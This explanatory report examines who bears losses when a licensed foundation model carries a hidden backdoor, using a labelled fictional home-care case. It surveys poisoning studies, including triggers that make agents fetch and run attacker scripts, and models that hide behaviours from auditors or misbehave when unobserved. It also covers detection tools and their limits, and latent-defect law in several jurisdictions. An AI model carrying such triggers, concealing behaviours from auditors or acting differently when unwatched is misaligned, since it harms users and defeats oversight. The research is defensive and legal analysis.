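# Who bears the loss when a licensed foundation model carries a hidden backdoor

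## What a hidden backdoor is and who can lose by it

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other firms build products. The company that trains it (the developer) licenses it to another company (the deployer), which turns it into a product for people and businesses, such as a coding assistant or a helpline. A hidden backdoor is behaviour concealed in the model that stays dormant until a particular input or condition (the trigger) sets it off, so a product can run for months before anything goes wrong. When something does, someone gets hurt or loses money, and whoever planted the backdoor may be untraceable or unable to pay. One of the remaining parties must then bear the loss. Which one depends on the contracts between them, product liability law and the law of negligence, which do not always assign the loss to the same party.

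### How a backdoor works

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts foundation models with the narrow models that preceded them. Engineers trained a narrow model on data from one field, so software for steering cars could not diagnose patients. Developers train a foundation model on much of the text on the internet and then refine it with further training, and the same model can write software and answer customers' complaints. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are very large tables of numbers that training adjusts step by step, rather than in a list of rules that an engineer could read.

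A backdoor is stored in the model's numerical weights. Microsoft, which in February 2026 released research on finding backdoors, describes one as an instruction the model learned in training to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. Malware in the program code around the model is an older problem, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained backdoored models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. One token in a thousand came from documents tying a trigger to a harmful command. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it, so the attacker could later rewrite the script without touching the model again. The team then gave the models clean further training that turned them into agents, programs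 that act on a computer by issuing commands. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 92.7% of the test requests containing the trigger produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and they did as well as clean models on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so a deployer testing the model on normal work would have found nothing wrong. It is not certain that the result carries over to commercial foundation models, which are far larger, though the attack worked better at each step up in size.

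The results depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% is for file paths containing the word "anthropic", which a computer at the targeted company would produce in normal work. A string of ten odd punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, reached only 10.5%. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will become suspicious. The file-path result suggests that a trigger that is rare elsewhere can be routine for one victim, so the person who sets it off may be an innocent user making an everyday request.

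A backdoor differs from an ordinary bug because someone planted it deliberately and chose a trigger condition that testing would miss. This means there was deliberate wrongdoing somewhere in the supply chain, even if every company that later handled the model is innocent. A bug is unintended, and somebody usually runs into it as use grows. The two can be hard to tell apart, since Microsoft allows that benign failures can also produce backdoor-like behaviour.

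In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. In NIST's classification, this requires only the ability to query the model. Planting a backdoor requires control of the weights or part of the training data. NIST also describes attacks that combine the two, by poisoning a model so that a planted word or phrase works as a universal jailbreak. A user who types that phrase looks like the culprit, although the weakness came with the model.

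A later hack happens after the model has reached the deployer, for example when an intruder breaks into the deployer's servers or hides instructions on a web page that the assistant reads. The timing matters a great deal for liability, because a backdoor that came with the model may be a latent defect, meaning a flaw present at delivery that a reasonable inspection would not reveal. Some harm will require both a backdoor and a later attack, as when the trigger is a strange string that an attacker has to place on a web page. The developer will then probably blame the attack.

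### What the customer gets to see

Most frontier developers keep the model on their own machines and sell hosted access to it. The deployer sends inputs through a programming interface and receives outputs, along with whatever documentation the developer publishes. As Ramakrishnan explains, the deployer cannot inspect or alter the weights directly, though it can sometimes order a customised copy through the same interface, and the developer can monitor use and cut off access at any time. The developer can also swap the model behind the service, so a backdoor may arrive long after the parties sign the contract.

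Other developers license the model's weights. The deployer receives the files under a contract and runs them on its own hardware, so it can test the model as it likes and keep an untouched copy. Some detection tools, including Microsoft's scanner, require the files. But the files don't include a record of the training data, so the deployer still can't search for the poisoned documents.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download, usually under a licence that disclaims all warranties. Ramakrishnan stresses that releasing them is effectively irreversible and that anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A deployer that downloads open weights can inspect them as freely as a paying licensee can, but it may have no promise it can enforce against anyone, and it may not even know who last changed the file.

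### Who could have planted it

An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems. Developers scrape text from so many places that, as NIST notes, an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains a published dataset points to and replace their content. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the hypothetical attacker did not need to know the model's design or how it would later be trained. Even when poisoned text made up one part in 200,000 of the training text, the largest model sometimes produced the harmful command. The experiment assumed that the poisoned documents reached the training corpus, but a developer that filters its data might keep some of them out. A developer attacked in this way is also a victim, though it may have been careless.

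A rogue employee on the training team may be able to plant a backdoor directly by changing the data, the training code or the finished weights. NIST considers attacks by people who control the training code hard to defend against. The developer did not want this backdoor, but it hired the employee and granted the access. Many legal systems make employers liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, but it is debatable whether that rule covers sabotage of the employer's own product.

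The developer may also have known about the backdoor, or may have planted it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to attack the supply chain for AI agents. In one, the attacker acts as a model provider and publishes weights that already contain the trigger, and an unsuspecting company builds on them. Further training by that company does not reliably remove the backdoor. NIST cites research in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own data) and other work in which they survived added safety training. A developer may also find a backdoor after release and keep quiet, which is perhaps more likely.

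Anyone downstream who alters a model or uploads it again could also add a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points to more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so one more change would not stand out, though this is not evidence that any of them contains a backdoor. Adding one has also become easier, as *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) shows: AI agents put backdoors into image-reading models by editing the weights directly, without any training.

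A deployer can even accidentally add a backdoor to a model that the developer delivered clean. Companies often fine-tune an agent on examples that a stronger model collects by browsing the web. Boisvert and colleagues showed that hidden instructions on a web page can corrupt those examples and give the fine-tuned agent a lasting backdoor.

Telling these origins apart afterwards is hard. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend keeping the base version of a model so that investigators can try to reproduce a harmful output on it. They argue that if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the later customisation. That is sensible for most faults, but it can mislead when the fault is a backdoor, because a backdoored base model is designed to pass standard tests. The comparison then works only if investigators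 have recovered the trigger from the incident and can feed it to the base model.

### The legal ideas

Under contract law, the developer owes the deployer what the licence promises, and the deployer owes its customers what its own terms promise. Tort law covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other, so an injured user can bring a tort claim against a developer with whom she has no contract. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a contract between the firms can affect which of them bears the risk of liability. Such a contract generally cannot take away the claim of an injured outsider who never agreed to it, however.

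Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which the claimant normally has to prove. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, since state courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. US courts often apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims over defective products, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If an outsider poisons the training data so skilfully that no careful developer would have noticed, a negligence claim against the developer fails, but a strict liability claim may still succeed.

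Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Negligence law protects against it only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under current doctrine, the consumer cannot recover from the developer in negligence.

Recourse is the right of a party that has compensated a victim to recover the money from another liable party. Victims tend to sue the closest party that can pay, so the company that pays first may not be the one that bears the loss in the end.

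As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied any of this to a backdoored foundation model. The nearest disputes concern AI systems that did harm without a concealed trigger. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida treated a language model as a product and let product liability claims over a chatbot go forward in May 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*). Ramakrishnan notes that the case has since settled, so there was no final judgment on whether the model is a product. A German court has held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

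In September 2026, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, and the case is still at an early stage. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. In all three disputes the main defendant both made and ran the system, so they offer little guidance on dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer.

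### A worked example

With no real case to follow, an invented one has to serve. Every fact and figure in it is fictional.

Suppose a deployer licenses a foundation model and builds a home-care assistant on it. The assistant reminds people to take their medicines, organizes their documents and books visits from carers. It works well for months. Then an ordinary phrase in a routine message triggers a backdoor hidden in the model. The assistant tells one user to take a dangerous dose and deletes private files users had stored with it. A care agency that runs its bookings through the assistant loses business while the service is down. The deployer has to recall the product and clean up the damage.

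| Loss | Who suffers it first | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | One user | €300,000 |
| Destroyed private files | Several users | €50,000 |
| Lost profit | The care agency, a business customer | €400,000 |
| Recall and clean-up | The deployer | €2,000,000 |
| Total | | €2,750,000 |

The deployer paid €150,000 in licence fees over the last 12 months. The total loss is just over 18 times that, which matters if the contract ties its liability cap (the most one party can recover from the other) to the fees.

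On these facts, €2,400,000 of the €2,750,000 is pure economic loss, since neither the agency nor the deployer suffered injury or damage to its own property. The injured user and the people who lost their files will probably claim first against the deployer, whose product they used, and a deployer that pays them will seek recourse from the developer. Who pays can depend on who planted the backdoor and on whether the deployer had hosted access or the weights themselves, so the facts leave both open.

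## How well a backdoor can be detected, and by whom

Who bears the losses in the worked example depends partly on whether anyone could have found the backdoor before it was triggered. The test for a latent defect is what a reasonable inspection would have revealed, and the test for negligence is what a careful firm would have checked. The EU's development-risk defence depends on whether scientific knowledge allowed anyone to discover the defect at all. The technical evidence suggests different answers for different parties, because many detection methods need the model's weights and some need things that only the developer has.

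### Why safety training and ordinary testing are not enough

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then trains the misbehaviour away, even made them harder to detect. A developer therefore can't use its safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested.

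In 2020, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started a larger programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It held up better as models grew but needs far more computing.

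The detectors also flagged some clean models because those models had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, so a deployer needs other evidence to show that someone sabotaged the model before delivery.

The detectors could also be fragile. Four of them had perfect scores on one set of language models. When the evaluators ran the same four on 12 models whose backdoors fired less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, so it probably excluded most of those a deployer would pay to license.

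### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft designed its scanner for someone who has the model files but doesn't know what to look for. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and the right prompt can make them reproduce those examples. Also, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then produces less varied output than usual.

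The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue writing, under 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model and the type of backdoor, the true trigger turned up in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.
2. It groups similar texts together and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
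3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect on the model and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step, for a candidate *x* and ordinary prompts *p*, is

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate (roughly, how much the candidate influences the processing of the prompt). H measures how unpredictable the output is, with small corrections for degenerate answers. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low.

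The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them itself. In 41 models the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). In the other six the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though the team reports this only for the fixed-phrase test. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

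Suppose a deployer puts the chance of a fixed-phrase backdoor at 1 in 100. If the scanner misses 12% of such backdoors and always passes clean models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. This reduction is useful, but it applies only to the type of backdoor tested.

The home-care assistant has a different type of backdoor. The last step of the scan needs a measure suited to the behaviour, and the team built two. One detects when answers to unrelated questions become alike, and the other detects insecure code. Neither would detect a dangerous dose of medicine. The team also set γ and δ differently for its two types of backdoor. So whoever runs the scanner needs some idea of what kind of harm to look for, even though they don't need to know the trigger in advance.

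The first step is also in some doubt, because Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. They tested the scanner's premise but not the scanner itself. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it may miss some types of backdoor.

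Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time or price for a scan. But a scan involves no model training, so a deployer that can afford to run the model can presumably afford to scan it.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

To detect a backdoor without relying on memorisation, Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

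One of their test models had a backdoor that activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter produced a gap about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor would have known roughly where to look. For each of the eight backdoored models, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts and placed those related to the trigger well above chance. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

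These results may overstate the method's performance somewhat, since the team deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, and each audit requires a short training run and a person to interpret the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

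Other methods need the exact model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several of these methods on five types of backdoor in a model with four billion parameters. The best one placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. This isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for and a real auditor would not. They also trained control models on the same prompts without a backdoor, which showed that two apparent detections were not real detections. No single method worked against both of the countermeasures they tried.

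A trigger can sometimes be read from a suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested this on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, using the original model and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. In all 14 cases, the method's top candidate among about 50,000 word fragments was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The method fails against an attacker who knows about it, and Khilar makes no claim for models much larger than a billion parameters.

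A deployer could use these last two methods to check its own fine-tuning, or a retrained model downloaded from a stranger. They are much less useful if the backdoor was in the developer's base model, because the deployer has no clean original to compare it with. The developer might have one if it kept copies from earlier in training.

### Testing without the weights

A deployer with hosted access, like any auditor it hires, usually has to rely on questioning the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *AuditBench*, using 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted up to ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generates varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue. Tools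 that read the model's internals did worse than this tool, so access to the weights doesn't automatically make an audit better.

Questioning would probably work less well on a backdoor than these numbers suggest, because several of the behaviours tested, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The best tool also requires raw text input, which a hosted service may not accept.

Narrower behaviour is much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. An auditor using any of five fixed sets of prompts detected nothing without knowing which politician the model favoured, even if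 the auditor knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. With the politician's name, the best set succeeded in only 17% of 30 attempts.

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. They asked another AI model to rate samples of the data, and the model identified poisoned examples even when these made up only about 3% of it, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Normally only the developer can run this check. The 250 documents in the 2025 study would be a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model, far below 3%, so a developer that screened its data and missed them would not necessarily have been careless.

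Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report the most promising result for hosted customers in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and observe how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn it faster than one that does not. In one experiment, five models misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls.

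The auditor can run this test without knowing the trigger, but has to guess the behaviour and supply examples of it (450 in that experiment). This is easy for some products. A company selling a medicine reminder, for example, should be able to think of dangerous doses without knowing anything about backdoors. The test also seems to need little computation, at 100 training steps per run by default, though an audit takes several runs. Kane and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning services developers already sell could support such tests with some changes, so a customer using a hosted model would need the developer's cooperation. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

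### What the undetectability theorems prove

Better tools will not necessarily solve the problem, since some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In both, "undetectable" means that no efficient test can detect the backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

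A malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient tester who can only query the model will find any input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security already relies on.

The second result holds even if the tester has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only two simple designs: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It also assumes that certain lattice problems (for the first design) and sparse principal component analysis (for the second) are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds a theorem for networks whose first layer is a compressing matrix of random weights.

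None of these theorems shows that backdoors in a large language model are undetectable to someone who has its weights. A developer that cites them to argue that nobody could have found a particular backdoor is overstating what they prove. A deployer with hosted access has a better argument because the first theorem applies to any classifier, but the deployer would also have to stretch that theorem to cover a language model.

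Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule entered the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by repeating the training procedure that taught it to the model. These examples are hard to get, since in practice they come from attack exercises or from analysing incidents. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, so the result offers little to a deployer inspecting a new model.

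### After the backdoor has fired

Investigation becomes much easier once an incident has revealed the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models in which simple classifiers learned to recognise from a model's internal activity when a known backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A court will also already know the trigger, and it may underestimate how hard the backdoor would have been to find before the incident.

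Knowing the trigger doesn't make the model safe to use again. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too, so blocking the exact phrase may not be enough. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The home-care company would probably have to replace the model rather than patch it, which helps explain why recall and clean-up can cost more than the injury.

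### What each party can inspect

None of these studies reports what an audit costs, so the table compares costs only roughly. None tested what ordinary users could find, so the last row is an inference from the access users have.

| Party | What it can inspect | Tests open to it | Cost and main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, any saved earlier versions, outputs | Data screening, scanning, comparison with earlier versions, questioning | Data screening costs more as the training set grows and can miss a few hundred documents |
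| Deployer with weights | Weights and outputs, but usually not the training data | Scanning, comparison with a clean public model, partial fine-tuning, questioning | From a scan without training to a short training run for each audit; often no clean original to compare |
| Deployer with hosted access | Outputs and the developer's documentation | Questioning; partial fine-tuning if the developer supports it | Questioning needs no special hardware but is weak against narrow triggers; tests need repeating when the model changes |
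| User | The product's answers to the user's own inputs | Ordinary use and reporting odd behaviour | Almost no cost, but the user will probably discover the backdoor only by setting it off |

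## How the law of latent defects treats concealed behaviour

A patent defect is a flaw that a reasonable inspection at delivery would reveal, and a buyer who accepts the goods anyway usually can't claim for it later. If the inspection would have missed the flaw, the defect is latent, and many legal systems let the buyer claim after discovering it. For a backdoored model, the outcome depends on whether the backdoor was there at delivery, whether the deployer should have found it, whether the developer knew about it, and when the time limit for suing starts. Legal systems differ most on the last two.

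### Was it there, and should the deployer have found it?

A backdoor in the weights exists from the day the deployer receives them, even if it stays dormant for years. A deployer that licensed the weights and kept an untouched copy can prove this fairly easily by trying the trigger on the copy after an incident. A deployer with hosted access has no copy, and the developer may have replaced the model several times since the contract began.

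Legal presumptions do little to help a buyer prove that a defect existed at delivery. Louisiana law, whose rules on hidden defects resemble the French ones, presumes this only if the defect appears within three days of delivery, according to Justia's *Art. 2530. Defect must exist before delivery* (2011). A buyer can still prove it by inference from the circumstances. In Justia's *Rey v. Cuccia*, a 1974 case, the Louisiana Supreme Court held that the lower courts had required too much proof from a buyer whose recently purchased trailer broke up in normal use. The same inference would be much weaker for a model that the deployer had fine-tuned repeatedly over several years.

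What counts as a reasonable inspection depends on the buyer. Courts can expect little inspection from a deployer with only hosted access. A deployer with the weights could have run Microsoft's scanner, and a developer might argue that a professional buyer who skipped it should bear the loss. The argument is weak in the home-care assistant's case, because the scanner would probably have missed that backdoor. It could become stronger for fixed-phrase backdoors if scanning becomes routine.

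### The French guarantee

The French guarantee against hidden defects is in articles 1641 to 1649 of the Civil Code. Moulin Roty's *Articles du Code civil relatifs a la garantie des vices cachés* (2023), a shop's notice to customers, reprints the main ones. Article 1641 makes the seller liable for hidden defects that make the thing sold unfit for its intended use, or that reduce its usefulness so much that the buyer would have refused it or paid less. A backdoor probably meets that test before it does any harm, since few companies would knowingly pay full price for a model that contained one. The seller is not liable for apparent defects (article 1642), but it is liable for hidden defects it did not know about, unless the contract excludes the guarantee (article 1643).

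The buyer can return the thing and recover the price, or keep it and recover part of the price (article 1644). A seller who knew of the defect must also pay all the buyer's damages (article 1645), while a seller who did not know owes only the price and the costs of the sale (article 1646). The remaining articles cover the time limit for claims, sales ordered by a court, and goods that perish because of the defect.

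In the worked example, the developer would owe much more if it knew of the defect. If a court took the last 12 months' fees as the price, a developer that did not know would repay €150,000, about 5% of the total loss. A developer that knew would owe those fees plus, in principle, the €2,000,000 cost of the recall and whatever the deployer had to pay its users and the care agency.

French courts generally presume that a professional seller knew of a defect, and the seller cannot rebut the presumption. Éditions Lefebvre Dalloz's *Contrat & patrimoine* summarises a ruling of 5 July 2023 about a tractor with a faulty engine. The seller argued that the fault was completely undetectable and that the presumption violated its right to a fair trial. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a professional seller has the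 skill to judge its goods and that the presumption forces it to check them carefully before selling.

This reasoning fits backdoors awkwardly, since careful checks may not find them. But it suggests that a developer could owe full damages even if it proved that an outsider had poisoned its data and that no known test would have revealed the poisoning. The theorems on undetectable backdoors would, if anything, help the deployer rather than the developer, by supporting the deployer's argument that the defect was hidden.

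The presumption of knowledge also weakens contractual exclusions, because article 1643 allows them only to a seller who did not know of the defect. French courts make an exception when both parties are professionals in the same field, and a developer would probably argue that it shares a field with a company building AI products.

The guarantee covers business buyers as well as consumers, as the French government confirmed in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale. A later buyer can also sue the manufacturer directly. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre mixte, 21 juillet 2023, n° 21-17.789* (2023) allowed a man who had bought a used Nissan from another company to sue the firm that first sold it. By analogy, a care agency that bought a product containing the model might be able to sue the developer. A foreign-law clause in the developer's contract with the deployer would not bind the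 agency, because the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 28 mai 2025* (2025) held that such a clause does not bind a later buyer who never agreed to it.

### Louisiana's rule for manufacturers

Louisiana calls this kind of claim redhibition. *Art. 2520. Warranty against redhibitory defects* (Justia, 2022) lets a buyer cancel the sale if the defect makes the thing useless, or so inconvenient to use that the buyer would not have bought it. A less serious defect entitles the buyer only to a price reduction.

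In Louisiana, a seller who did not know of a defect gets a chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the seller must return the price with interest and reimburse certain expenses, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 2531. Liability of seller who knew not of the defect*. A seller who knew of the defect also owes damages and reasonable attorney fees. The state treats manufacturers as knowing about defects in what they make, according to FindLaw's *Art. 2545. Liability of seller who knows of the defect*.

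Louisiana's presumption of knowledge is narrower than the French one because it does not cover every professional seller. A developer that trained the model looks like its manufacturer, but a company that only resells it does not. The reseller can recover its loss from the manufacturer if the defect existed when the manufacturer delivered the product, and a contract cannot remove that right. A deployer that builds its own assistant is in a worse position than a reseller because it may count as the assistant's manufacturer and be liable to its customers as if it had known about the defect.

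### Does a licence count as a sale?

The guarantee in both codes is written for a thing sold, but developers normally license their models. No court appears to have decided whether either guarantee covers a model licence, and the answer probably depends on the licensing arrangement.

A permanent licence to the weights for a single payment comes closest to a sale. In UsedSoft v Oracle (2012), the EU Court of Justice treated a permanent, paid-for licence to downloaded software as a sale under copyright law. A French court might find that ruling persuasive, but it would not have to apply the same definition of a sale to hidden defects.

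A licence that lasts only as long as the deployer keeps paying looks more like a lease than a sale. Article 1721 of the French Civil Code provides a separate guarantee for leased things, which covers defects that prevent their use, even if the owner did not know of them. A deployer could try to rely on that article instead, though it is uncertain whether model weights count as a thing that can be leased.

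The French and Louisiana guarantees are least likely to apply to hosted models, which deployers are least able to inspect, and to free open weights, which come with the fewest promises. Hosted access looks like a service because the deployer never receives the model. Free open weights have no price to return, and their publisher may not be a seller.

### Silence under the common law

In England and most US states, a seller has no general duty to disclose defects. A buyer who complains that the seller kept quiet usually has to show that the seller knew of the defect and either had a duty to disclose it or actively hid it. A duty to disclose can arise when the seller tells a half-truth, or when an earlier statement becomes false and the seller does not correct it.

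Suppose a developer publishes a safety report stating that it found no hidden behaviour in its model. A month later, one of its employees finds a backdoor, but the developer leaves the report unchanged. A deployer that relied on the report would have a good argument that the developer had to correct it. If the developer never knew about the backdoor, that argument fails, because concealment by the attacker does not count as concealment by the developer.

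The law firm CMS notes that fraud or deliberate concealment can be fairly difficult to prove in English claims for latent damage. A deployer would need the developer's internal messages and test results, which it normally sees only after suing. Without proof that the developer knew about the backdoor, the deployer has to rely on warranties, the licence contract or negligence. The American Law Institute has proposed a warranty against known hidden defects in software. This would remove the need for a separate duty to disclose, but the deployer would still have to prove that the developer knew.

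### When the time for suing runs out

A concealed trigger causes particular problems with limitation periods, the deadlines for starting a lawsuit. If the period starts at delivery, an attacker can wait until it expires before activating the backdoor.

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of goods in every US state except Louisiana. Courts sometimes apply it to software, but whether a model counts as goods is disputed. The New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale* sets out section 2-725, which gives the buyer four years to sue. The period normally starts at delivery, even if the buyer doesn't know of the breach, and the contract can shorten it to as little as one year but cannot lengthen it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Statute of limitations in contracts for sale* has the same wording, which includes one exception. If a warranty explicitly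 extends to future performance, and the buyer has to wait for that performance to discover the breach, the four years start when the buyer discovers it or should have.

In France, the buyer must sue within two years of discovering the defect and within 20 years of the sale by the party being sued. The Nissan ruling settled a disagreement over the 20-year limit. Under the current text of the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 2534. Prescription*, the buyer has one year from discovery to sue a manufacturer, and no more than ten years from the contract. To sue a seller who did not know about the defect, the buyer has one year from discovery or two years from delivery, whichever ends first.

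In England and Wales, a contract claim normally expires six years after the breach. The *Latent Damage Act 1986* is more generous to negligence claimants. *LIMITATION* (Hatfield, 1989) explains that before the Act a claimant could have a right to sue a negligent builder or adviser without knowing it. The Act allows six years from when the claim arises or three years from when the claimant knows the relevant facts, whichever ends later. Normally nobody can sue more than 15 years after the last negligent act. The Act does not cover personal injury, which has its own rules, and it does not create a right to recover pure economic loss.

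Suppose the developer in the worked example delivers the weights on 1 March 2027. In one version, the trigger fires eight months later, on 1 November 2027, and investigators trace the harm to the delivered model on 1 February 2028. In the other, it fires in year five, on 1 September 2031, and investigators trace the harm on 1 December 2031. The table gives the deployer's last date to sue under each rule, assuming the rule applies to the licence and the tracing date counts as discovery.

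| Claim | Trigger fires after eight months | Trigger fires in year five |
|---|---|---|
| UCC, ordinary warranty | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2031, six months before the trigger fires |
| UCC, explicit warranty of future performance | 1 February 2032 | 1 December 2035 |
| French guarantee | 1 February 2030 | 1 December 2033 |
| Louisiana, against the manufacturer | 1 February 2029 | 1 December 2032 |
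| Louisiana, against a reseller that did not know | 1 February 2029 | 1 March 2029, before the trigger fires |
| England and Wales, contract | 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2033 |
| England and Wales, negligence | 1 March 2033 or later | 1 December 2034 or later |

With the early trigger, the UCC gives the deployer about a year longer than French law does. With the late trigger, an ordinary UCC warranty claim expires before the trigger fires. The two English negligence dates are the earliest possible, because it is unclear when the deployer's claim arises. A court might decide that the deployer suffered its loss on receiving a defective model, or only when the trigger fired.

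The parties can also dispute the date of discovery. A digest of French appeal rulings from cours-appel.justice.fr (2021) describes a claim over faulty timber in which an expert wrote a letter blaming bad drying at the factory instead of bad installation. The court counted the time limit from the date of that letter. By the same reasoning, the French period for a backdoor might start when investigators trace it to the delivered model, which could be long after the first strange output. Delaying the investigation would be risky, however, because the English Act counts facts that the claimant could reasonably have discovered with expert help.

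French law also protects a deployer whose customers sue late. The deployer has two years from the day a customer sues it to claim against its own supplier, as bjda.fr (2024) explains in a comment on the 2023 rulings. If the care agency sued on 1 June 2033, the deployer would have until 1 June 2035 to sue the developer.

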